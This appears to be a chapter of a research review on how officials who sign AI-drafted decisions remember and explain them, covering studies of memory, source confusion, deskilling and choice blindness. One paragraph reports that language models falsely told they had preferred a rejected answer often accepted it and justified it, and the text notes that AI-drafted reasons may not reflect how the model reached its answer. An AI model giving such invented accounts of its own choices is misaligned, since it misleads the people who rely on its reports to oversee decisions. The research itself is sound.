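Much of the evidence about machines as memory partners is older and concerns computers and the internet. The best-known study is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), in which Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner reported four experiments. They argued that the internet had become part of people's transactive memory, and that people remember less of what they expect to be able to look up.

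Their first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. After attempting difficult trivia questions, students named the colour of words on a screen. They took an average of 712 milliseconds for words to do with computers and 591 for other words. Sparrow and colleagues inferred that computers were already on the students' minds and distracted them from the colours. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science* (2018), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated this experiment and 20 others, using samples about five times as large on average. They confirmed 13 of the 21 results but not this one, so there is now little reason to rely on it.

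The better-known claim about memory rests on the other experiments, so that failure does not settle it. In one, participants typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected erasure later recalled more, while telling participants to remember the statements made no clear difference. Schooler and Storm (2021) found the difference in recall between savers and erasers again, but only when people had reason to think the saving was reliable. This fits Wegner's theory well, since it makes sense to forget something only if the partner can be trusted to keep it.

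In the last experiment, which had fewer than 40 participants, the computer told people it was saving each statement in one of six folders with names such as "Facts" and "Data". People later recalled 49 per cent of the folders but only 23 per cent of the statements. The folder test was easier, so this gap may not show that people remember where to find something instead of the thing itself. The researchers prompted people with the subject of each statement when asking for its folder, and a guess had a one in six chance of being right, whereas people had to write down whatever statements they could remember.

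When the study appeared, *The Psychologist* pointed out that it had not involved the internet, and that people might also remember less of what they write in a notebook or tell a friend. This objection counts more against the name "Google effect" than against the theory of transactive memory, which Wegner first developed for people who tell things to their partners.

A later meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, adds little certainty. Gong and Yang (2024) linked intensive internet searching to "Google effects". The link was stronger for phones than for computers, and weaker among people who already knew more. But the effects they counted included outcomes as different as mental load and confidence in one's own abilities, so their result is weak evidence about whether saving something makes people forget it. The evidence for that claim comes mainly from the direct experiments,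 which support a modest version of it. An officer who trusts her software to keep a file will probably remember less of what was in it.

### Mistaking searchable knowledge for one's own

Transactive memory requires people to know which memories are theirs and which belong to someone else. Two series of experiments suggest that searching the internet makes these harder to tell apart.

Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, asked people questions such as how a zip works. Some looked up the answers online, while others could not use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics, such as why Atlantic hurricanes are more common in late summer, without looking anything up. Those who had searched rated themselves about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, although their searches had taught them nothing about those topics. Across nine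 experiments, the difference persisted when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when the searches turned up no answer.

*People Mistake the Internet's Knowledge for Their Own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 participants. People who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory than people who answered unaided. They also predicted, wrongly, that they would do better on a later test without the internet. The overconfidence shrank when Ward slowed the search results down or had people attempt an answer before searching. Ward argues that when results arrive quickly, people have no time to notice that they do not know the answer.

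The increase in confidence seems solid. In four further experiments, Eliseev and Marsh (2023) confirmed that people who searched for explanations rated their own ability higher than people who only read them. The cause is less certain. Eliseev and Marsh got the same increase by showing people a list of search results, with short previews, before they read the explanations. Those people had not searched for anything, so their confidence may have come from finding the explanations familiar rather than from confusing the internet's knowledge with their own.

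These studies concern search engines and general knowledge, whereas a signer works with an assistant on a particular file. A similar effect is likely, because the assistant's summary is at least as quick and easy to read as a page of search results, but this would need its own test. The effect would make it particularly hard to account for the decision later. An officer who knows that she depends on the software to understand a file has a reason to save its notes or ask more questions before she signs. If she believes that she understands the file herself, she may do neither, and discover her mistake only when the tribunal asks her to explain.

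## What people remember and understand of work done with AI

An officer saves her notes before signing in case she forgets the case, so whether she bothers depends on how well she expects to remember it. Working with AI can weaken her memory of the case a year later, her ability to understand it again when she rereads the file, and the skill she would need to work it out from the beginning.

### Cognitive offloading

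*Cognitive Offloading* (2016), by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, reviews the research on using outside aids to reduce mental work. It covers acts as simple as writing a shopping list, setting a reminder or tilting one's head to read a crooked page. People offload more when a task is hard or there is a lot to remember, and less when the aid is slow or awkward to use.

In Risko and Gilbert's account, people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how well they expect to do with and without it, and they can be wrong about both. Someone who underrates her memory will set reminders she does not need, while someone who overrates it will fail to write down things she later forgets. An AI system's fluent summary can distort this choice if it leads an officer to overrate both the software and her own grasp of the file.

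Offloading usually helps with the task at hand but causes problems later if the aid is missing. People in the experiment with typed trivia forgot what they had saved, which matters little if the saved copy contains everything they would have remembered. When the officer receives a drafted decision, she may also offload the weighing of the evidence. If she never compares the man's statement with his employer's, she has no comparison to remember, and the refusal letter may give only the result.

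Some researchers suspect that habitual offloading also weakens thinking more generally. *PAUSE* (2026), which reviews studies of AI and offloading, describes Gerlich's study of 666 people, in which those who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking. The link was strongest among younger users. But the correlation could also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more.

### The generation effect and source memory

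People remember words and ideas better when they come up with them than when they read or hear them. Psychologists call this the generation effect. For instance, someone who has to complete the pair "hot, c___" will usually remember "cold" better than someone who reads both words. An officer who writes her own reasons for a refusal gets this benefit, which she would not get from reading a finished draft.

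Source memory is memory of where an idea or text came from. An officer might remember that a man left his job over unpaid shifts, but not whether the man said so, his employer said so or the software inferred it. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) explain source memory with the source monitoring framework, the leading theory in the field. According to this theory, people work out where a memory came from using clues in it, such as how a page looked, where they were or the effort of thinking. When these clues are weak, people rely on how familiar or easy the idea feels.

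People remember things better when they produce them themselves, but can find it harder to identify the source if other people's contributions were similar. In an experiment by Landau and Marsh, participants alternated between solving word puzzles and copying sentences supplied by the experimenter, and later misattributed much of the material. Chatbot text seems especially likely to cause such confusion because it deals with the user's problem, reads easily and often ends up in the same document as the user's own writing.

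### Who had the idea?

Zindulka and colleagues tested this with 184 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants first suggested five ideas, of a few words each, for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans. They then wrote a sentence developing each of their 40 ideas. In both stages they alternated between working alone and using a chatbot. When using the chatbot, they could paste in its text and delete parts of it but not type their own, so the researchers knew where each idea and sentence had come from. In this two-by-two design, the idea and the sentence could each come from the participant alone or from work with the AI.

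About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI. Few had expected a memory test. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants were right.

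| Idea | Sentence | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 98% | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 97% | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 95% | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 88% | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues summarise the largest drop by stating that the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95 per cent lower when the idea came from the AI and the participant wrote the sentence. This does not mean that accuracy fell by 95 per cent. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

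Idea and sentence both alone: 0.924 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 12.2

Idea with AI, sentence alone: 0.377 ÷ 0.623 ≈ 0.61

The second figure is about 5 per cent of the first, which is why the odds fell by 95 per cent. Accuracy fell from 92.4 to 37.7 per cent, a drop of about 55 percentage points, or three-fifths of where it started. If accuracy had fallen by 95 per cent, people would have been right less than one time in twenty. Changes in odds look especially large when accuracy starts close to 100 per cent. For the source of the sentences, the odds fell by 65 per cent in the same condition, while accuracy fell only from 91.5 to 79.0 per cent.

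Still, 37.7 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants in this condition claimed the chatbot's ideas as their own in about 62 per cent of cases. Putting an idea into their own words may have made it feel like theirs. But the test showed them only the sentences, so some may have recognised a sentence as their own and assumed the idea was too. That assumption would produce the pattern in the table, with good scores when the idea and the sentence came from the same source and poor scores when they did not. An officer rereading an old letter would face the same difficulty, because she would see the wording but not the source of the reason behind it.

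Participants were also too confident. When the AI had supplied the idea and they had written the sentence, they rated their confidence about the idea's source at 80 out of 100 on average, compared with 85 when they had done both alone, even though their accuracy was far lower. In mixed cases, their confidence also did not predict whether a particular answer about an idea was right. At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences.

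Some participants also remembered work they had never done. When they saw an unfamiliar sentence about a problem they had worked on, they said they remembered the sentence 39 per cent of the time. An officer who has signed hundreds of similar refusals could easily make this mistake and tell a tribunal about a check she had actually made in another case.

A signer who approves a draft without changes is most like the people in the bottom row. She will probably know that software wrote the letter, but she is the most likely to forget having dealt with the case. A signer who edits the draft, as careful reviewers often do, is closer to the mixed rows. A referee might accept the software's reason for a refusal, rewrite the paragraph in clearer English and later remember the reason as her own. In one sense it is, because she considered and adopted it. But if it was wrong, her office needs to know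 that it came from the software, which may be making the same mistake in other cases.

The participants were brainstorming with nothing at stake and could not consult their old chats. A signer with a saved chat history could look up where an idea came from if she suspected her memory might be wrong.

### Quoting one's own essay

An experiment on essay writing attracted far more attention, though its evidence is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people from Boston-area universities into three groups of 18. One group could use ChatGPT, another a search engine without AI answers, and the third had no aids. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write an essay on a question such as whether true loyalty requires unconditional support. They wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity, and the researchers interviewed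 them afterwards.

After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users (83 per cent) could not quote a sentence from the essay they had just finished, compared with two in each of the other groups. None of the ChatGPT users quoted their essay correctly. Even so, nine of them said the essay was entirely their own.

The results were less alarming in later sessions, when participants knew that the interviewer would ask for a quotation. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* reports that four of the 18 ChatGPT users failed to quote correctly after the second session and six after the third, compared with two in each of the other groups both times. Most people could therefore remember a sentence from an AI-assisted essay if they expected the question. This is encouraging for sign-offs, since an organisation can tell its signers that someone will ask for their reasons. But participants had to remember the sentence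 for only a few minutes, and memorising a sentence takes much less work than understanding an argument.

Only 18 people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided used it. Kosmyna and colleagues reported weaker connections between brain areas in the people who had just switched to writing without ChatGPT, and they call the supposed lasting harm of relying on it "cognitive debt". On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, they ask readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary.

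In January 2026, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues published a detailed critique, *Commentary on Kosmyna et al.* They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found that the original paper contradicts itself about the fourth session. It reports in one place that people who had switched away from ChatGPT quoted more accurately than those who had switched to it, and the opposite in another. The weaker connections in the brain recordings could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking.

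The small sample matters less for the quotations in the first session, because a difference of 15 people to two is too large to blame on chance. The bigger problem is that people who cannot quote a text may still understand it. Stanković and colleagues argue that remembering the meaning would matter more than reciting a sentence, and that ChatGPT's sentences may have been more complex and so harder to memorise. An officer who cannot quote her refusal letter may still be able to explain that the man had resigned without first raising his complaint, and reciting the letter would not show that she knew whether the rule it cites applies.

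The interviewers asked participants to summarise their main arguments, which is much closer to what a tribunal would want, but the paper does not report how well the participants did.

### Understanding code written with AI

Experiments with programmers measure understanding more directly, because researchers can ask what a piece of code does and mark the answer right or wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of the programmers had used it before. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request, and the other half worked without AI. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

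Those who had worked with the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others 67 per cent. The largest gap was on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people who worked unaided learned this by making more errors and having to fix them. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, because some participants spent several minutes writing their questions to it. However, everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people without it did not.

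Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
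| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows did about as well as the group without AI, or better. The top row is the most relevant to sign-offs, because those participants let the assistant do the writing, as a signer does, and then questioned it about the result. They took four and a half minutes longer than the people who let it write everything and asked nothing. But there were only two of them, and they may have been unusually curious or capable. Anthropic's own account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), does not claim that the way people used the assistant caused their scores, and it notes that a quiz taken straight after the task may not predict what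 people will know later.

The quiz tested whether people had learned a new tool, whereas a signer needs to understand a particular piece of work. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of understanding in *(Im)Paired Programming*, where 54 computer science students each built a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards the students answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code, which they could not look at except for extracts in some of the questions.

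The students with the agent produced better websites in less time, but they understood their code much less. When everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help, the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent had given its users better code to start from but left them less able to work with it.

With the agent, beginners handed in code as accurate as that of more knowledgeable students, but understood less of it. A manager who saw only the finished websites could not have told which students could explain theirs.

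Students who reviewed the agent's edits more closely tended to understand the code better. The six who sometimes let edits through by sending their next request averaged 61.5 per cent on the questions. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 77.7 per cent, although they had started with more knowledge than the other agent users. They still averaged less than the students who had written their own code. If the same holds at work, even a conscientious reviewer will usually understand a piece of work less well than someone who did it.

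The students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, whereas Zindulka's participants overestimated their memory. The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A person who knows she does not understand something can ask questions or refuse to sign, which makes her ignorance less dangerous than false confidence. But several students said they had not wanted to review the changes because they could see that the website worked.

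### Working the case out again

An officer who remembers nothing about a refusal can still go back to the file and work out whether it was right, provided she can decide such cases without the software. This gives her a new justification, not her original reasons, but it can expose a mistake and may be all that a tribunal can get.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and similar systems. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also take over when the automation fails. But skills fade without practice, and an operator who has only been watching the process knows less about its current state than one who has been running it. The better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets, and the harder the problems are when she has to step in. Bainbridge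 also noticed that the first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them by hand, which their successors would not have done.

In a benefits office, referees who have written rulings for twenty years can judge a draft against their own, but someone who joins after software starts drafting the rulings may never write one. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and may become less able to recognise a strategic omission. This worry is plausible, since reviewers are already bad at noticing what a text leaves out, but the article offers no measurements of such lawyers.

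Some evidence about people who are still learning comes from outside the laboratory. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they later did worse on supervised retention tests. Some Anthropic employees have said they worry about losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticise code.

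The best-known evidence that experienced professionals lose skill after working with AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the software, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before its introduction to 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

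The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over years. The doctors may still have had the skill but looked less carefully because they had got used to waiting for the software to mark things. This would be just as bad for patients, but the remedy would differ, since habits of attention may recover sooner than lost expertise. A study that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the software for several months, then tested them all without it, would give a clearer answer.

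Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseers need to know what the system is doing, judge it critically and understand the work itself. All of this takes practice, which people get less of as agents do more of the work, so they are least prepared for the rare, difficult cases where they are most needed.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them. This reply shows that adapting would be hard, but not that people will fail to do it. They also rely partly on people's own accounts of losing concentration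 and on Kosmyna's brain recordings, which are weak evidence for a lasting loss of ability.

Mitchell and colleagues are more convincing in their reply to another objection, that the problem is only a lack of information, which better explanations and fuller logs would solve. They agree that these would help, but point out that people need judgement to use them. A complete record of how an AI system reached a refusal is of little use to an officer who can no longer tell whether the reasoning is sound.

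The evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Most of the research behind it concerns people who used AI to do their own work, and it suggests that they lose practice when they hand the work over. But people can stay in practice while overseeing AI, as a radiologist does when she reads each scan before looking at the software's marks. The danger is greatest where people sign drafts instead of doing the work that used to teach them how to judge a draft.

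### Decisions from months ago

The programmers in these experiments answered questions about their code on the same day, the essay writers tried to quote their essays within minutes, and Zindulka's participants waited about a week. None of the experiments asked people about a real decision they had signed months before, which is what an officer faces at a tribunal.

The results could be better or worse in her case. She is a trained professional making a decision that matters to someone, and both facts should help her remember it. But she signs many similar letters, has far longer to forget each one, and may have used several versions of the software by then.

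A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose signed decisions at random from six months earlier, ask the signers for their reasons, first without the file and then with it, and compare the answers with notes and logs from the time. They would need to include decisions made without AI, because officers forget those cases too. They would also need to know which signers had checked their drafts properly, perhaps from corrections in the logs. A tribunal could then estimate how often careful signers forget their reasons, and so how far it should count a failure to remember against a signer.

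## Why a confident explanation afterwards proves little

People can give detailed and sincere reasons for a choice without knowing what led them to make it. Psychologists found this in people deciding alone, decades before anyone could ask an AI system for help. A tribunal will probably still trust an officer who explains her refusal fluently more than one who has forgotten it.

### The stockings experiment

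Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have influenced them when the researchers asked.

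Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, not by remembering how they made it. For example, a stocking's weave is a more plausible reason for choosing it than its place on a table. Such an explanation may be correct, but an outsider could have come up with it too.

Nisbett and Bellows used a job application to test whether people know what influenced their judgements. Participants read a woman's file, rated her, and estimated how far details such as a spilt cup of coffee had affected their ratings. Other people guessed the effects from a short description instead of the file. For ratings of her intelligence, participants' estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the outsiders' guesses reached 0.98. For how much they liked her, the participants' correlation was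 −0.31, and the outsiders did about as badly. Critics later objected to the statistics, and their reanalysis suggested that participants had some insight into their own judgements.

Another study in the same paper is closer to reading an AI draft before deciding. Students estimated how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some students first learned what one person had done. That example swayed their estimates heavily in some cases and not at all in others, but they reported a moderate influence every time. An officer may be just as unable to say how much a drafted refusal swayed her.

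Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stockings case concerns the causes of people's thinking, not the thinking itself, and so does not show that introspection is untrustworthy. A shopper could truthfully report comparing the weave without knowing that position had biased the comparison. Similarly, an officer could truthfully tell a tribunal that she weighed two statements without knowing that the draft had made one seem stronger.

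### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch individual people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed the participant the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

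Participants objected immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials (13 per cent). Including suspicions they mentioned later raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Many participants defended the face they had rejected, sometimes by citing features that only that face had. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. But some explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

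Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swaps but were too polite to object. The effect also extends beyond photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) swapped jams and teas that shoppers had just chosen, and the shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, they detected no more than half.

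### Wu's swapped answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the method on people paid to compare AI answers, whose comparisons developers use to train language models. Fifty annotators each read 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. In four cases, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. They could no longer see the two answers side by side.

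The 50 annotators pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of them pointed out none. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by content and checked the results by hand.

| What the annotator wrote | Justifications | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 18 (9.0%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen ("recall") | 69 (34.5%) | Praised details about Columbus that were only in the original choice |
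| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer ("accepted") | 42 (21.0%) | Praised a list of steps that was only in the swapped answer |
| Gave vague praise that fitted either ("generic") | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

One annotator had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the page showed an answer that called Lucifer himself a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

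Only the 42 "accepted" justifications clearly took their reasons from the rejected answer, so the 91 per cent figure is not the share of people who invented their reasons. The 69 "recall" justifications may have been genuine, since annotators could have written them from memory without rereading the page. Twenty of the 50 annotators showed some awareness of the swaps by the end, including nine who described the trick afterwards but had never objected during the task. Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, who collect only the choice. It should matter to a tribunal, however, because an officer who notices a problem and keeps quiet has failed in a different way from one who notices nothing.

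Paid annotation is a poor model of professional sign-off. The annotators had no stake in the answers and had never seen the texts before. They agreed with the existing ratings of the same pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, when guessing would give about 50, so many of their choices were probably close to guesses, which people have little reason to remember. A benefits officer, by contrast, has training, written rules and a claimant who may appeal. Wu reports that people caught between a third and a half of the swaps in earlier research on moral attitudes, where they start with views of their own.

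In other ways the officer's position is worse. Wu's annotators had to justify their choices less than a second after making them, while she may have to justify hers a year later. Given these differences, we shouldn't expect 91 per cent of officers to defend decisions they never made. For a tribunal, the more useful result is that justifications after undetected swaps were no shorter than genuine ones and took no less time to write, so neither length nor writing time would have distinguished them.

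Defending a choice can also change what people think. Wu cites experiments in which people who had received the wrong face preferred it in later choices, and people whose political answers had been secretly reversed shifted their voting intentions. An officer who defends a refusal at an appeal may therefore be more convinced of it afterwards than she was when she signed it.

Wu also told 15 language models, most of them small or since superseded, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. When a model's earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5 per cent of the time. When the conversation contained only the choice, four models accepted it significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. An office that saves only the outcome of a case may get an invented explanation from its software as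 well as its staff.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required real understanding and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, and researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

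Trying to explain one thing seems to make people more modest about their knowledge in general. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms.

According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, part of the problem is that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. An officer may know that a rule bars people who resign without good cause, and assume she understands how it applied to a man who left over unpaid shifts. Asking her why she refused him may not reveal the gap in her understanding. Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth* quotes research by Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman in which people became less sure that they understood a public policy after trying to explain how it worked, but not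 after listing their reasons for supporting or opposing it.

### A ready-made rationale

The shoppers had to think of their own reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. A signer who uses AI receives reasons with the draft, written fluently and in the right legal form. She may later repeat them as her own in good faith, because people often forget which ideas came from the AI. The reasons in the draft may not even be the ones that led the model to its answer.

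Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, studied how such reasons affect moral judgements. They gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group answered alone. The second heard six actors on a video call give the same scripted answers, most of which went against the usual view. The third heard these answers from what seemed to be an AI system. For the fourth group, the supposed AI added a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

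The AI that gave reasons swayed people considerably more than the AI that gave none, and about as much as the human majority did. But with roughly 40 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the AI with reasons and the majority. These two groups differed more clearly in how often people wrote something on a private form that didn't match what they had said aloud. This happened in 56 per cent of answers among people who faced the majority, but in only 2.6 per cent among those who heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons had changed people's minds, whereas the majority had mostly changed what they said in public.

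In interviews afterwards, one participant who had heard the AI's reasons admitted to "something of a hint" but still felt that "the authorship was mine". Venerina and colleagues connect this with a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which people followed ChatGPT's moral advice and underestimated how much it had influenced them.

The new study needs repeating. The "AI" was a set of recordings that an assistant played, and the interviews were too few and informal to show how common such feelings are. The paper's description of its main measure is also confusing, because it counts closeness to answers derived from the uninfluenced group as a sign of influence.

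Reading an AI's explanation can also make people feel that they understand more than they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), AI-written explanations of another system's decisions raised 128 people's trust in that system and their ratings of how well they understood its decisions. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how well 85 people felt they understood material with how much they had learned. With a standard assistant, people felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. A likely reason, given in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), is that people find it hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or merely read a fluent one.

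People with a little knowledge may be most at risk. Palod and colleagues found that a short summary of the AI's reasoning did more harm than any other kind of explanation among people who were somewhat familiar with a problem but doubted they could solve it. A newly trained referee who reads a summary with each draft would be in a similar position.

### Whether AI-assisted signers should face a stricter test

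If people invent reasons even without help, it seems unfair to demand more of a signer who used AI. An official who reads a whole file may refuse a claim partly because they dislike the claimant's manner, yet sincerely give the tribunal a purely legal reason. Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that such invention is normal and that truthful reporting is "something that needs to be argued for", though they called this a radical reading. A tribunal that accepts the official's reasons would then have no grounds for rejecting the same reasons from a colleague who approved an AI draft.

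One reply is that someone who did the work has read the evidence, so a lawyer can cross-examine her on it. He can ask what the employer claimed, which passage she doubted and how she resolved the conflict. Her account of what she read may be accurate even if she is wrong about what decided the matter. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they paid attention to and what they intended, and that this can make them better informed than an observer.

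Nisbett and Wilson also discuss studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, who could report with some accuracy how much weight they had given to different pieces of information. They suggest these professionals were simply remembering the rules they had learned. If so, the finding gives the reply little support, because an officer who skimmed the draft learned the same rules and can recite them just as well.

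The evidence for the objection is strongest for quick choices between faces, jams or stockings. There is much less evidence about decisions that people reach by applying written rules to a file. Wu's "recall" justifications give the reply some support, because they suggest that people remember something of what they judged even when they miss a swap. Balepur's students also understood their code better when they had written it themselves. But none of these experiments ran the direct test, which would be to cross-examine both people who had decided alone and people who had approved a draft, and compare their answers.

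The objection does rule out a stricter standard for AI-assisted signers, since both officers should face the same questions. But the same explanation may be weaker evidence when it comes from the AI-assisted officer. An officer who decided without a draft most likely found her legal reasons in the file, whereas her colleague could have taken them from the letter she was approving.

Signers who use the same tool may also differ in how much of the evidence they see. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people checked facts with an AI system and could open the documents it had used. Those who said they relied on the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less were more likely to use the documents. A tribunal would therefore learn more by asking what an officer read than by asking whether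 she used AI.

### Questions that test an explanation

How much an explanation proves depends on how easily a careless signer could have given it. Suppose that half of all officers check their drafts properly. If 80 per cent of the careful ones can explain a refusal convincingly, and 60 per cent of the careless ones can do so after reading the file for the hearing, the chance that a convincing officer was careful is:

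0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

The tribunal started at 50 per cent, so it has learned very little. A question that 70 per cent of careful officers but only 20 per cent of careless ones could answer would be much more useful:

0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

Nobody has measured the real rates, but Nisbett and Wilson suggest a way to find good questions. They would credit people with awareness of their own thinking only if people's reports of it were more accurate than an outsider's guesses. A tribunal can similarly ask whether a colleague who first saw the file that morning could have given the same answer.

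| Question for the benefits officer | What it tests | How an officer who skimmed could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| What did the employer tell the office that is missing from the letter? | Whether she read the evidence | By reading it before the hearing |
| If he had complained to his manager before resigning, would you still have refused? | Whether she understands how the rule applies | By knowing the rule well |
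| What other outcome did you consider, and what ruled it out? | Whether she weighed alternatives | By inventing one |
| What did you doubt or change in the draft? | Whether she checked the software's work | By guessing, if nobody kept the earlier version |

Asking questions with changed facts is a good way to expose someone who is only repeating the draft. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. However, these questions test what the officer understands now. If she has worked the case out properly since signing, she will answer them well, even though she formed her justification after she signed.

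The last two questions in the table concern what happened at the time, so they are more useful for detecting an explanation constructed afterwards. They are also easy to answer falsely, even in good faith. An officer who says she considered allowing the claim may be describing what a sensible person would have considered. Specific answers help if someone can check them. If she says she corrected the date of the man's resignation, for example, someone can compare the two versions of the letter, provided the software kept both.

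The tribunal should ask about the past before the officer rereads the file, because afterwards even she can't easily separate what she remembers from what she has just read. It should also ask early. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped over time, since people forget the details that influenced them and fill the gaps with plausible causes.

A careful officer may be unable to answer any of these questions a year later, so failing to answer them does not prove that she never checked. An office could ask a sample of its signers the same questions on the day they sign, when they are much less likely to have forgotten the answers.

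## What records of the AI's reasoning can restore

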